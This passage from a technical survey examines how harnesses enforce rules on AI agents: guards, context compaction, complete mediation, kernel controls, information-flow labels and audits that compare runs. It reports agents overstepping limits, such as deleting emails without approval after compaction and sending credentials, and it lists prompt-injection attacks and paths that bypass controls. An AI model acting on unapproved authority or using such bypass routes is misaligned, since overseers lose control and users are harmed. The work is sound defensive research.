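A guard can also enforce a mistake. In the purchasing test, Zhang and colleagues had another model reword the user's requests, and the matcher's accuracy fell from 100% to about 97.6%. Over 44 turns, this cut the guard's success from 1.00 to 0.78 and the directive's from 0.92 to 0.58. The transcript and the checklist, which don't use the matcher, did not get reliably worse. If the matcher mistakes a new request for a finished step, the directive marks the request as done, and an agent that follows the directive skips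 it.

This problem was worse on PM-Bench, where an agent goes through a simulated week and must act on each of 81 intentions when its cue appears, such as a mention of a person or a time of day. The agent usually has to interpret a short story to decide whether a cue has appeared. The scores below combine the share of due intentions the agent acted on with the share of its actions that were due, and a perfect score is 1.

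| What the agent received | 235B model | 35B model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Transcript alone | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Checklist of intentions and cues | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Directive | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Guard that follows the matcher's judgement | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Guard that refuses only finished or cancelled intentions | 0.72 | 0.66 |

With the smaller model, the guard that relied on the matcher refused about 22 choices per run, about 17 of which were correct. Such a guard enforces the matcher's judgement, and here the matcher recognised only 37% of the intentions that were due. All the runs repeat one simulated week, so the ranking might change in a different week. The result still fits the purchasing test, where a small drop in the matcher's accuracy did a lot of damage.

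*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested three commercial coding agents on boundaries such as a forbidden route to a service and a planted instruction, with and without a 278-word rules file. In 90 steps behind a guard, the agents tried to cross a boundary five times, three times without the file and twice with it, which is too few to show whether the file helped. All five attempts came from OpenCode running a DeepSeek model, and the guard blocked every one. An error in the test script also left the guard on at three of the four boundaries both with and without the rules file, so the test couldn't show what the file does there on its own.

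There was some sign that the text influenced behaviour. In all five runs of one test without the file, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the project. With the file, it tried to use one only once, and the guard stopped it. But the file also hurt performance on ordinary programming tasks. One rule called for a safeguard against duplicate requests, and another told the agent to do exactly what the task asked. When the two clashed, three of the four agents tested on these tasks did what the task asked. OpenAI's Codex CLI followed the safeguard rule, and its pass rate on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%.

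### Rules that disappear in compaction

In all of these tests, the rule was in the context when the agent had to apply it. In long sessions, the rule may no longer be there, because the harness compacts the conversation by replacing older parts with a summary.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, gave an agent an inbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". The agent could delete emails without any further check. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the harness replaced it with a summary, a step called compaction. The scripted user told the agent to continue but didn't approve anything. The researchers took 20 of these sessions and continued each in five ways. The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 resulting sessions, but afterwards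 it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them.

The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions, and in 28 of the 75 where the summary had lost the instruction. When the scripted user repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In one, it wrote something resembling an approval itself. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool, and eventually deleted eight emails. So losing the instruction explains much of the damage, but repeating it did not make the agent reliable. A guard that required a recorded approval would have refused the deletions in all of these sessions.

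ConPact, the researchers' benchmark, measures the loss more widely. It inserts 15 kinds of standing instruction into long chats, tool-use sessions and research tasks, compacts each one into a summary, and checks whether the instruction is still there. On average, only 17% of instructions survived. Of 126 instructions from real reports of software problems, no method kept more than 28.6%. Summaries are supposed to preserve the goal, the progress so far and the next steps, and an instruction such as "show me drafts first" is none of these. Instructions were more likely to survive if they were stated firmly or placed near the end. Repeating them also helped, but the benefit levelled off after about 30 mentions.

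The loss also depends on how much the harness compresses the context. ConPact's compression was severe, with summaries on average 182 times shorter than the original context. *Facts as First-Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026) placed 20 project requirements, such as using only servers in the EU, in an 88-turn conversation. After one round of compaction, to about a ninth of the length, 91% of the requirements remained. But a long-running agent compacts its context repeatedly, and only 62% remained after two rounds and 46% after three. The model continued with full confidence and produced work that broke the missing requirements.

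*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured what agents do after such a loss, using seven models from different families and 1,323 short episodes. In each episode, the agent is given a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and is later asked to do something that breaks it. No model broke the rule while it was in the full context. After one compaction, the average violation rate was 30%, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. In a wider set of compacted episodes from five of the models, agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where it survived compaction and in 38% of the 315 where it did not.

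Chen's agents never broke a rule before compaction, while Zhang and colleagues' agents often broke rules that were in their context. The tasks probably explain the difference. Chen's episodes end with a single request that plainly breaks one rule. In Zhang and colleagues' purchasing test, the agent has to work out 44 times what the rule implies as the project changes, and one mistake fails the episode.

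Chen also tested agents on summaries written by a different model. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of cases when it used its own summaries and 53% when it used DeepSeek's, so its good result in the main test came mostly from how it summarised. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for a company's own policies, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 for prohibitions that models tend to respect anyway, such as not deleting a live database. Rules that depend most on the context are therefore the most likely to be broken when compaction removes them.

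### Keeping rules out of the summary

A rule can survive compaction if the harness stores it separately. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message as it arrived and copy any lasting instruction into a list, which the harness added after the summary. The list kept 90–95% of the instructions in the three ConPact settings. Compliance rose from about 54% to 93–96% on questions with two possible answers, where guessing would give 50%. Instructions about actions, such as "don't send anything without asking", were the hardest to catch, and the list kept 88% of them.

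Chen pinned rules that the harness had already identified, meaning the harness reinserted their exact wording after every compaction. This brought violations back to 0% for all seven models and took about 47 tokens. In a separate test with three models, agents with pinned rules completed 99% of permitted actions, so the models were not just refusing more often.

The model still has to interpret pinned rules alongside the other text in its context. When a later message falsely claimed to come from the operator and to cancel the pinned rules, the violation rate rose from 0% to 17%. Adding a note that nothing in the conversation could override the rules reduced the rate only to 10%. An attacker can also plant an instruction for the summarising model to leave out a rule. Pinning protects against this because the rule's exact wording is restored after compaction, whatever the summary contains.

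### Revoking access in a message

Suppose the email assistant's user revokes access, as in P3, by typing "please stop sending emails for me" at 14:00, and this message is the only record of the revocation. An email to the builder is still on the assistant's to-do list. At 15:00 the harness compacts the conversation, and the summary keeps the unsent email as the next step but omits the revocation. The assistant then sends the email, although nobody attacked the system and the model followed the instructions in its context.

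Pinning the message would probably prevent this failure. It would not help much if an email arrived at 16:00 claiming that the user had restored access, since the model would have to choose between the two texts. The revocation could also disappear if someone rolled back the session to undo a mistake. Shah and Kathrotia therefore argue that the harness should keep active approvals in a separate store that the agent cannot modify and that rolling back the conversation does not change.

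If the guard reads P3's yes or no from that store before every send, neither a bad summary nor a forged email can change the decision. The harness still has to set the value correctly. If the user presses a button labelled "revoke access", a few lines of code can set it. If she types a sentence instead, a model has to recognise the sentence as a revocation, and that model can fail in the same way as the matcher in the purchasing test. A missed revocation leaves the guard allowing every email, while a false one blocks emails she wanted to send. False revocations are easier to notice and correct, which is a reason to let typed messages withdraw access but require a button press to restore it.

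## Whether every action passes the point of control

The guard that enforces P3 can refuse any `send_email` call. But if the assistant can run shell commands, it could write a program that contacts the mail server directly, and that email would never reach the guard. A guard's guarantee covers only the operations that pass through it, even if someone has proved that all its decisions are correct.

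Security researchers call Anderson's "always invoked" requirement complete mediation. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which takes the principle from a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, points out that mediation is complete only if the agent cannot act without going through the guard, so nobody can establish it by examining the guard alone.

### How an action misses the guard

An agent can sometimes achieve the same effect with a different tool, such as by sending text to a stranger in a calendar invitation. *Metis* (2026), a paper on a system for checking agents' tool calls, cites a study that found that Claude Code's permission system can apply different checks to tools with equivalent effects.

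An approved command can also start other programs. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a guard that inspects tool calls for a forbidden `git commit`. If the commit is inside a script that the agent wrote earlier, the guard receives only the command to run the script.

Running several actions at once can create another gap. Many agent frameworks can pause a run until a person approves an action. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six of them, five of which pause for approval before the action runs. In all five, the pause stopped only the action awaiting approval, and another action from the same step went ahead. If the email assistant proposed a transfer and a confirmation together, the builder could receive the confirmation while the user was still deciding whether to pay.

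Live models driving unmodified frameworks triggered this flaw in 215 of 1,200 runs. On ordinary customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time, so the flaw appeared only when planted instructions provoked it. Khan's repair is a separate gate that every outside effect must pass through. When no effect had another route, the gate blocked every violation in the tests, and it added about a millisecond per write. The operating system can close off other routes for network traffic, but whoever installs the gate has to do so for shared files and messages between local programs.

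An action can also run before the guard takes effect. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three vulnerabilities in which Claude Code processed material from a project folder before asking whether the user trusted the folder. In one, a downloaded project could include a settings file with a command that ran at startup. Anthropic fixed this by leaving such settings unread until the user accepts.

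### Fifteen paths and eight placements

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) lists 15 paths from a model's output to an effect and eight placements for a control, to work out which actions a control checks. The simplest placement is no control. Others put a gateway between the harness and its tool servers (separate programs that offer tools to the agent) or put checks inside the harness. The last puts the control in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which every program must call to open a file, start another program or use the network.

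An action counts as checked if it passes through the control, and as prevented if a separate mechanism, such as a network filter, blocks it. If it takes effect without going through either, it has bypassed the control. The table gives the expected outcomes for four of the placements, marked "depends" where they vary by installation.

| Path | Gateway for remote tools | Gateway for all tool servers, direct network traffic blocked | Harness's own checks | Kernel |
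|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that works only in the harness's memory | bypassed | bypassed | checked | bypassed |
| File or network operation by the harness's own code | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked |
| Program that the harness starts | bypassed | bypassed | checked | checked |
| Direct network connection | bypassed | prevented | bypassed | checked |
| Request through a helper program on the same machine | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked |
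| Call to a tool server over HTTP | checked | checked | checked | checked |
| Call to a local tool server through pipes | bypassed | checked | checked | checked |
| Call to a local tool server by another local channel | bypassed | checked | checked | checked |
| Tool that itself calls a tool server | depends | depends | bypassed | checked |
| Delegation to another agent | depends | depends | depends | checked |
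| Job given to a scheduler or system service | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | depends |
| Process that keeps running after the call returns | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked |
| Effect of the model's text without a tool call | bypassed | depends | bypassed | checked |
| Request to a tool server other than a tool call | depends | depends | bypassed | checked |
| Request from a tool server back to the harness | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked |

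With no control, every action counts as a bypass. If the operator keeps the gateway for remote tools but blocks direct network traffic, the first column instead lists direct connections as prevented, and the outcome for effects without a tool call depends on whether they use the network. Of the two remaining placements, one combines the harness's checks with a gateway, and the other puts a policy engine such as Progent inside the harness. Toyoda and colleagues give both the same outcomes as the harness's own checks.

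A gateway for remote tools reliably checks one of the 15 paths, the harness checks five, and a control in the kernel could check 13. Five paths bypass every placement below the kernel: the harness's own file and network operations, requests sent through a local helper, scheduled jobs, processes that keep running after their call ends, and requests from a tool server back to the harness.

The entry for the harness's own operations is debatable. Toyoda and colleagues give Claude Code's file-editing tools as an example, but Anthropic says that at launch, Claude Code required users to approve writes. A harness can evidently check the request to edit a file, even if it doesn't check the file operation that follows.

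Toyoda and colleagues also conclude that combining placements below the kernel adds information but no coverage. That holds for the five paths but seems too strong as a general claim. The harness's checks cover local programs that a gateway misses, and a network block stops direct connections that the harness misses, so using both would cover more than either alone.

### Comparing the controls' logs with the kernel's record

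Toyoda and colleagues tested the expected outcomes with 15 fixed actions. Seven were tool calls, and the other eight included writing files, starting processes, opening network connections and reading credentials. They replayed the actions through a real harness, without a model, so every run was the same. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened, and the framework compared this record with each control's own log.

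Before each run, the framework tried an action that the policy had to refuse, and started the test only after the refusal appeared in the log. Otherwise, a control that was still starting up would have looked like one with poor coverage. The framework accepted a logged refusal only if the kernel sensor found no sign that the action had happened.

With Microsoft's agent governance toolkit as the gateway and the harness's own checks on, the controls checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect unchecked. In a test with the gateway but not the harness's checks, Toyoda and colleagues blocked direct network traffic, which prevented two of those eight actions.

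The kernel placement performed much worse than the table suggests. Its control, ActPlane, checked and allowed six actions, denied one and missed eight, including all seven tool calls. The other miss was a kind of network message that ActPlane does not yet cover. A kernel control checks only operations to which its developers have attached a hook, a point where the kernel runs their code, so this placement could cover at most 13 paths.

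The test actions used only four of the 15 paths: the harness's own operations, direct network connections, and calls to tool servers over HTTP and through pipes. The other 11 rows, including every "depends", are based on analysis. Toyoda and colleagues drew up the list with help from two language models and may have missed some paths. Such counts can change a lot. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a tool gateway built into an operating system's kernel, withdraws an earlier claim that the system checked all 123 paths. A later measurement found 59 paths, of which the system checked 43.

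guardscope also measures only whether an action reaches a control. A gateway that approved everything would still count as checking every call it received.

### Coverage and meaning

When the assistant emails the builder through a gateway, the gateway receives the name of the tool, the recipient and the text. A kernel sensor would record that a process had connected to the mail server's address, but not what it sent or which tool call caused the connection. It would also record activity from programs on the same machine that are unrelated to the agent.

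A kernel control that records only connections can't enforce P1 or P2, because it doesn't receive an email's text or a transfer's amount. It could enforce P3 for email sent from that machine by refusing every connection from the assistant to the mail server after a revocation, although this might also stop the assistant from reading mail.

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for systems that secure agents' actions, accepts kernel controls only as a backstop. According to the specification, they can enforce fixed prohibitions but can't determine whether an action fits the user's intent or whether several actions together break a rule. ActPlane is a partial counterexample to the claim about several actions, because it can require tests to pass before a commit. Toyoda and colleagues likewise recommend combining kernel controls with checks inside the harness.

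Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, try to recover some of the missing meaning by running each command provisionally:

1. Tether runs the command in a disposable layer over the file system and holds its network requests at a proxy.
2. It records the requests that the command makes to the kernel and translates them into actions such as "copy" or "upload".
3. It checks those actions against the policy.
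4. If the policy permits all of them, Tether keeps the file changes and forwards the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

The translation is deliberately cautious. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as containing data from the first, even if the script wrote something unrelated. In tests on two sets of coding tasks, Tether blocked every attack whose actions it could trace. It also wrongly blocked 2.3% of harmless runs in one set and 5.0% in the other. These figures exclude attacks that involved databases, background services or other state that Tether does not trace, and attacks that broke no rule about files, networks or privileges.

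### Leaving the agent no other route

An operator can confine the agent so that all its paths to the outside cross one boundary. *Kairos* puts the whole agent in a small virtual machine whose only connections to the outside are a shared folder, the network and a terminal. A tool call and a script written by the agent both appear at this boundary as file operations or network requests, so the guard doesn't need a complete list of the agent's tools.

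This guarantee assumes that the virtual machine has no other channel and that the host computer and the guard work correctly. It also assumes that the model provider does not collude with an attacker, because the guard logs traffic to the provider but doesn't block it. The checks added about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 per network request, which is negligible next to the time a model takes to respond.

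The bigger drawback is that a policy at the boundary can refer to a destination or a file path, but not to a tool or the role of an argument, so it doesn't cover some legitimate actions. *Kairos* normally refers these to a language model. When it refused them all instead, the share of AgentDojo tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 85.1% to 42.7%. AgentDojo only simulates its tools, so the researchers passed the calls through an adapter instead of the real boundary. The experiment therefore tested the guard's decisions but not the virtual machine.

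Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine that could reach only the folders the user had selected. Any failure while the virtual machine was starting made Cowork unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside and kept only code execution inside. It also moved local tool servers outside, partly because some had to work with databases and other programs on the user's computer. Anthropic now treats these servers like any other software users install, so their actions no longer cross the virtual machine's boundary.

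Companies often run security software that looks for suspicious activity on employees' computers, but isolation prevents this software from inspecting the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. Isolation can also fail through misconfiguration, as it did in 2026 incidents covered in a later section.

### Blocking network traffic and withholding credentials

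Claude Code uses a lighter sandbox that lets the agent read files and write inside the project but denies network access by default. The sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, because users no longer had to approve actions that could do little harm outside the project.

A network block can also work when the user has unknowingly given the harmful instruction. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code with a prompt that, among ordinary setup steps, asked it to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Defences that compare an action with the user's request could not detect the attack, because the user had made the request. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment, such as blocking the transfer and keeping the credentials out of reach, would work here.

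Most agents need access to some addresses, and approving an address allows everything the service there can do. Cowork, for example, has to contact Anthropic's service. Outside researchers reported an attack in which a file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The network proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on the approved list. Anthropic's new proxy accepts only requests that carry the session's own token, so it rejects an attacker's key. Anthropic notes that the standard isolation software had been dependable and that the proxy it had built itself had failed.

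Withholding credentials can protect a service even on paths that no guard checks. Without the password, the mail server will reject both a program the assistant wrote and a scheduled job. This works only for services that require a login, so it does not protect files on the user's machine. Any credentials the assistant does receive should be limited in scope. Cowork, for example, keeps the user's credentials outside the virtual machine and gives the machine a limited token for each session, which can be revoked without affecting the user's own access.

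*ZeroGate* (2026), which describes a gate for agents' actions, recommends that operators test this arrangement by attempting the protected operation with the agent's actual credentials, without going through the gate. They should then switch off the gate and confirm that no other part of the system can perform the operation. Running the gate in observation mode, which records its decisions without enforcing them, can reveal missing connections but can't show that the gate prevents anything. *ZeroGate*'s research version does not meet the requirement if the holder of its access token is hostile.

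### Enforcing rules in the kernel

ActPlane tracks the agent's activity in every program the agent starts. A privileged process loads the rules into the kernel before the agent begins, and the agent can add restrictions later but can't weaken the original ones. When a program in the agent's process tree opens a file, starts another program or connects to the network, the kernel checks the operation against the rules.

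A rule can have one of three effects. "Block" refuses the operation before it happens, which counts as enforcement in this report. "Kill" ends the program just after the operation, so it prevents harm only if the program has not yet done its damage. "Notify" sends the agent a message and lets the operation continue. When Zheng and colleagues had a model translate 607 rules from real projects, 66% of the resulting clauses only notified the agent. Those 607 were 45% of the rules in the projects' instruction files. Most of the others concerned file contents or the agent's style and reasoning, which ActPlane does not check.

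To test coverage, Zheng and colleagues took 38 rules and prepared five short histories for each. Two complied with the rule, and three broke it through a direct tool call, a script, or an auxiliary file that looked harmless. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, while three guards that inspected tool calls detected 34–40%. All the systems did about equally well on direct violations, but the tool-call guards caught almost none of those hidden in auxiliary files.

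ActPlane also intervened wrongly in 18 of the 76 compliant histories, mostly because the translated rules were too broad. The tool-call guards did so in 24 to 28. When refusals came with an explanation, agents went on to comply after 97.7% of detected violations, compared with 31.4% when they came with a bare error message.

In a second test, a model wrote rules for 361 workplace tasks from the task descriptions alone. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 of them. ActPlane stopped 78 of these, or 74%, but it also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. ActPlane slowed a replay of typical agent work by 1.9% with 32 rules loaded, and demanding workloads by at most 8.4%. Compatibility may be a bigger obstacle, since Toyoda and colleagues could load ActPlane on only one of the three Linux kernel versions they name.

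In the 28 unsafe cases that ActPlane missed, the harm was in a chat message, a file's contents, or a separate service where the agent had uploaded a file or changed a database. ActPlane had a suitable rule for the service cases, but the agent achieved the same effect through a path that had no hook. Zheng and colleagues propose extending the hooks to the protocols these services use, which would require ActPlane to interpret the content of each request.

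## How much history a decision needs and who keeps it

A guard that receives every operation may still lack the facts to judge it. For P1, the rule about personal data, the guard can decide on each email using only the list of approved recipients and a verdict on the body. P2 and P3 depend on what has already happened. Under P3, the call `send_email(builder, body)` looks the same whether or not the user has revoked access. With a daily cap of 500 euros, P2 permits `transfer(builder, 200)` if the builder has already received 200 euros that day and forbids it if he has received 400.

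A guard without records therefore cannot apply P2 or P3. It receives the same call in both situations, so it gives the same answer, which is wrong in one of them. Deciding at random doesn't help, because the chance of a refusal would also be the same in both.

The record can be small. P3 needs a single yes or no, while P2 needs a total for each recipient and day. A list of the people paid that day would not be enough for P2, because it would be the same after one payment to the builder as after two. The total must also outlast the task, because if it reset with each new conversation, the agent could pay the builder 500 euros in every one.

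Even a complete record of what the agent did is not enough to apply some rules. For example, checking that unapproved recipients learn nothing about the user's personal data requires a comparison with runs in which the data was different.

| Rule | Evidence needed besides the call | Smallest sufficient record |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | the approved list and a verdict on the body | no history |
| P3 | whether the user has revoked access | one yes or no |
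| P2 | what each recipient has already received | one total per recipient and day |
| Unapproved recipients learn nothing about personal data | what the agent would have sent if the data had been different | none from a single run |

### Consent that runs out over several messages

Agents do break rules of the same kind as P2. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, gave an agent running the open model Qwen3-30B a calendar task in which the user had consented to a limited amount of disclosure in total. Each step was acceptable by itself, but together the steps could reveal more than the user had agreed to. The researchers ran the task 60 times under each of three conditions:

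| Guard | Runs that exceeded the user's consent |
|---|---:|
| None | 22 of 60 |
| Compares each action with the declared purpose | 20 of 60 |
| Adds up disclosures and refuses any beyond the limit | 0 of 60 |

The second guard checked each action separately and made no reliable difference, since no single action looked wrong. The third blocked nothing in 120 harmless control runs, but this result is less informative because the guard applied the same limit that defined a failure. An agent running Gemma-4 never exceeded the consent in any condition, so how much a guard's running total matters in practice depends on the model.

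### Revoking tools after an untrusted read

A guard can also use its records to change which tools the agent may use. The capability monitor in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* keeps only a set $C$ of tools that the agent currently holds. It allows a call if the tool is in $C$ and refuses it otherwise. After each step $\ell$, it updates the set:

$$
\mathit{mnext}(C,\ell)=
\begin{cases}
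C\cup G(v) & \text{if } \ell \text{ is a trusted input } v,\\
C\setminus R & \text{if } \ell \text{ is an allowed untrusted read},\\
C & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

Here $G(v)$ is the set of tools that a trusted input grants, and $R$ is the set that any untrusted read revokes.

In the paper's example, Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent starts with the tools Fetch and Inbox. It looks up her account number and then reads the email, which contains an instruction to fetch a web address with the account number in it. Reading the email removes Fetch, so if the model follows the instruction, the guard refuses the call without having to judge whether the email is hostile.

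The paper compares an agent that uses this design with a reference agent that has the same plan and guard but never obeys instructions in untrusted text. The agent counts as secure if it has no leak that the reference agent lacks. The paper proves that every plan is secure in this sense if, at the first untrusted read, the guard permanently revokes every tool that a planted instruction could call. The proof matches the two agents step by step. When the model obeys a planted instruction, the guard refuses the call and nothing visible happens, so the reference agent can match that step by waiting.

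The theorem assumes that each planted instruction produces a single call, that when the model obeys doesn't depend on secrets or the guard's responses, and that the attacker cannot see refusals. It also requires a plan fixed before the agent reads anything untrusted. The email assistant's model chooses each call as it goes, so the theorem does not cover it, although the assistant's guard could use the same mechanism. If the guard revokes the tool for sending email, the agent cannot reply to the message it has just read. The theorem does not count this loss, because the reference agent has the same guard and cannot reply either.

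The paper's other examples show that the order of events matters as much as the record itself:

- If the agent reads an email and then a secret, and the guard revokes the sending tool only after that, a planted instruction can send the secret in between.
- If the guard allows one message per run and the planted instruction uses it first, the attacker receives a secret and the guard refuses the user's own reply. If the agent sends the user's reply before it reads the email, the allowance is already spent.
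- If a user approves the sending tool for one call, a planted instruction can use the approval for a different message. Approving the exact message prevents this, though an attacker who can time messages may still learn something.
- If the guard restores the sending tool at the user's next turn while the old email is still in the context, the model can obey the email then. The guard should restore the tool only when a new session has cleared the context.

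The second example also applies to P2. A cap of 500 euros limits what a thief can take, but a planted transfer of 200 euros could leave too little for the builder's invoice. The last example requires the guard's record to match what the model can still read, so the harness must report every new session to the guard.

### Labels that follow the data

Revoking a tool stops all its uses, including harmless ones. Tether, the system that runs commands provisionally, instead keeps a label for each file. Sistla and colleagues give the example of an agent that may read a confidential inventory and may upload harmless status reports to GitHub:

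| Step | Command | Report's label afterwards | Verdict |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upload the report | Public | allow |
| 2 | Copy the inventory over the report | Sensitive | allow |
| 3 | Upload the report | Sensitive | deny |

The commands in steps 1 and 3 are identical, so a guard without state would have to treat them alike. Tether refuses the second upload because the copy changed the report's label. If $\sigma(x)$ is the label of file $x$ and $\mathcal{T}$ is the label of everything the agent has read, two of its update rules are

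$$
\text{copy } s \text{ to } d:\ \ \sigma(d)\leftarrow\sigma(s)\sqcup \mathrm{loc}(d),
\qquad
\text{read } r:\ \ \mathcal{T}\leftarrow\mathcal{T}\sqcup\sigma(r).
$$

The operator $\sqcup$ combines two labels into the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both, and $\mathrm{loc}(d)$ is the location label of the folder containing $d$. A fuller version of the upload rule also checks $\mathcal{T}$, because the agent could type out something it read earlier.

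A guard could instead keep a log of past events and search it before each upload. According to Sistla and colleagues, rules over such logs can reconstruct only a fixed number of steps, so an agent could escape them by copying the inventory through one more temporary file than the rule covers. Labels move with every copy, so one rule covers a chain of any length. Sistla and colleagues developed the label-based system, and their comparison is based on the two designs. They could not run Dogwood, Amazon's log-based system, on their benchmarks, partly because its sandbox doesn't support arbitrary programs.

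These updates are exact only if the guard can determine what each operation does. With a typed tool such as `copy_file(source, destination)`, the arguments name both files. A shell command that runs a Python script may name neither. Working out exactly which data the script moved is impossible in general, so the guard must risk either missing real transfers or recording false ones. Tether translates commands cautiously, so it risks recording false transfers to avoid missing real ones. If the agent searches a folder with `grep -r`, the command opens every file in it, including secret ones. Tether treats the agent as having read the secrets even if the search printed none of them.

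Reads of this kind caused 17 of Tether's 74 false blocks. Another 50 came from edits to protected files that the task had not requested, and seven from contacts with undeclared hosts. Sistla and colleagues consider these last 57 blocks correct. There might be more false blocks outside these benchmarks, because they used traces from the benchmarks to refine the rules. They also gave Tether's rules and labels as text to the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode. It caught 89.2% of the attacks that Tether could trace, while Tether caught them all. Choosing only traceable attacks favours Tether, but the result suggests that a model given the rules in words applies them less consistently than code that updates labels.

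The labels also depend on translating system calls into actions accurately. An early version of Tether didn't track hard links, which give one file a second name. A model instructed to get past the guard succeeded in 40% of attempts at first and in none after the researchers fixed the gaps they found. The benchmarks contain attacks that no label would reveal, such as harmful code written to a file that the agent is allowed to edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require a model to inspect the content.

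### Rules that no single run can break

Pandey and colleagues describe an assistant that arranges a team meeting. The user lets it share when she is free or busy, but not why. In one run, a busy slot holds an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers 10 o'clock. In another, the slot holds a confidential interview, with everything else the same, and the assistant offers 11 o'clock. She is free at both times in both runs, so neither offer is wrong. Comparing the runs shows that the offer depended on why she was busy, and a colleague who knew the pattern could infer the interview from the 11 o'clock offer.

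To state the rule formally, let $\mathrm{low}(t)$ be the ordinary inputs of a run $t$, such as the user's request, and $\mathrm{hi}(t)$ the sensitive context, here the full calendar. The function $D$ extracts the part of that context on which the disclosure may depend, which is whether each slot is free. The function $\alpha$ extracts what matters in the agent's output $\mathrm{obs}(t)$, such as the slots offered and the recipient. A set of runs $S$ satisfies the purpose condition if, for all $t$ and $t'$ in $S$,

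$$
\mathrm{low}(t)=\mathrm{low}(t')\ \wedge\ D(\mathrm{hi}(t))=D(\mathrm{hi}(t'))
\ \Rightarrow\ \alpha(\mathrm{obs}(t))=\alpha(\mathrm{obs}(t')).
$$

The purpose condition requires that if two runs agree on everything that may influence the disclosure, they disclose the same thing. This makes it a hyperproperty, the computer science term for a condition on sets of runs. P1, P2 and P3 each apply to a single history, but a violation of the purpose condition always consists of two runs.

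Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that judges one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation of this condition. A set containing a single run always satisfies the condition, because the run can only be compared with itself and its output equals itself. Every run is therefore compliant when taken alone, so a monitor without false alarms cannot flag any of them. The result holds whatever the monitor observes and whichever model makes the decision.

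The theorem's strength depends on what counts as a false alarm. Because every run complies by itself, any alarm about one run is false by definition, even if the agent leaks. An email that said "I'm interviewing someone at ten" would also satisfy the purpose condition by itself, although a separate rule about consent would catch it. The theorem therefore rules out perfect precision but leaves open whether a monitor with a few false alarms could catch many leaks.

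A label-based guard doesn't solve the problem either. An offer of 11 o'clock contains only permitted information about free slots, so the guard has no labelled value to follow. Pandey and colleagues examined the published designs of six guardrails, including CaMeL and three other systems that track information flow, and found that none compares runs. They did not test the software, but their theorem implies that an implementation could do better only by comparing runs or accepting false alarms.

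They then gave the calendar runs to nine models, using ten scenarios with three repetitions each:

| What each model judged | Cases blocked or flagged, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The leaking runs, one action at a time | 0 for eight models; 3 for Kimi-K2.6 |
| Harmless runs, one action at a time | 0 for seven models; 2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro; 1 for Kimi-K2.6 |
| An obvious instruction to forward data outside | 30 for all nine models |
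| Both leaking runs together | 30 for eight models; 17 for Llama-4-Maverick |

All the models stopped the obvious attack, so they were not approving everything. Eight recognised the leak every time once they could compare the runs, so they had mainly lacked information. Llama's 17 shows that the information alone may not be enough. Pandey and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for the paired judgements. That rate would matter in use, because an assistant might choose between two free slots for no particular reason.

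### Accepting false alarms or comparing runs

An operator who wants to detect such leaks can either accept false alarms or compare runs. For example, a guard could block every message the assistant sends after reading the reasons for the user's appointments, but the assistant could then arrange few meetings. The operator could instead compare runs while the agent works or in a later audit. An auditor would give the assistant two calendars with the same free slots but different reasons for the appointments, and check whether its offers differ.

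Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two offers may differ by chance. The practical requirement is therefore that the reason must not change the probability of each offer. If $Y$ is the relevant part of the output and $H$ is the context that must not influence it, the requirement is

$$
Y \perp H \mid \mathrm{low}, D(\mathrm{hi}),
$$

which means that $Y$ is independent of $H$ once the permitted inputs are fixed. No finite number of runs can establish this with certainty. For any sample size, there is an agent that leaks so rarely that its results look almost exactly like those of an agent that doesn't leak. More runs reduce the size of a leak that could escape notice, but never to zero.

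Pandey and colleagues audited Claude Sonnet 4.6 in this way and found no leak in 80 scheduling runs, which is compatible with a true leak rate of up to 3.7%. Their first analysis had reported a significant difference. When they read the outputs, they found that the assistant had offered the same slots in both conditions and that their software had counted an incidental difference in wording. Such an audit therefore depends on measuring what the policy is about, which $\alpha$ has to define.

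If the component that writes the offer receives only the free and busy times, the reasons for those times cannot affect what it writes, so preventing their influence doesn't require detecting it. Pandey and colleagues note that this takes an extra run and that the assistant can no longer use the reasons to help the user, such as by leaving some time before an interview. Another option is to require the assistant to always offer every free slot in order. The permitted information then determines the offer, and an ordinary guard can compare it with the calendar.

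### Records the agent cannot change

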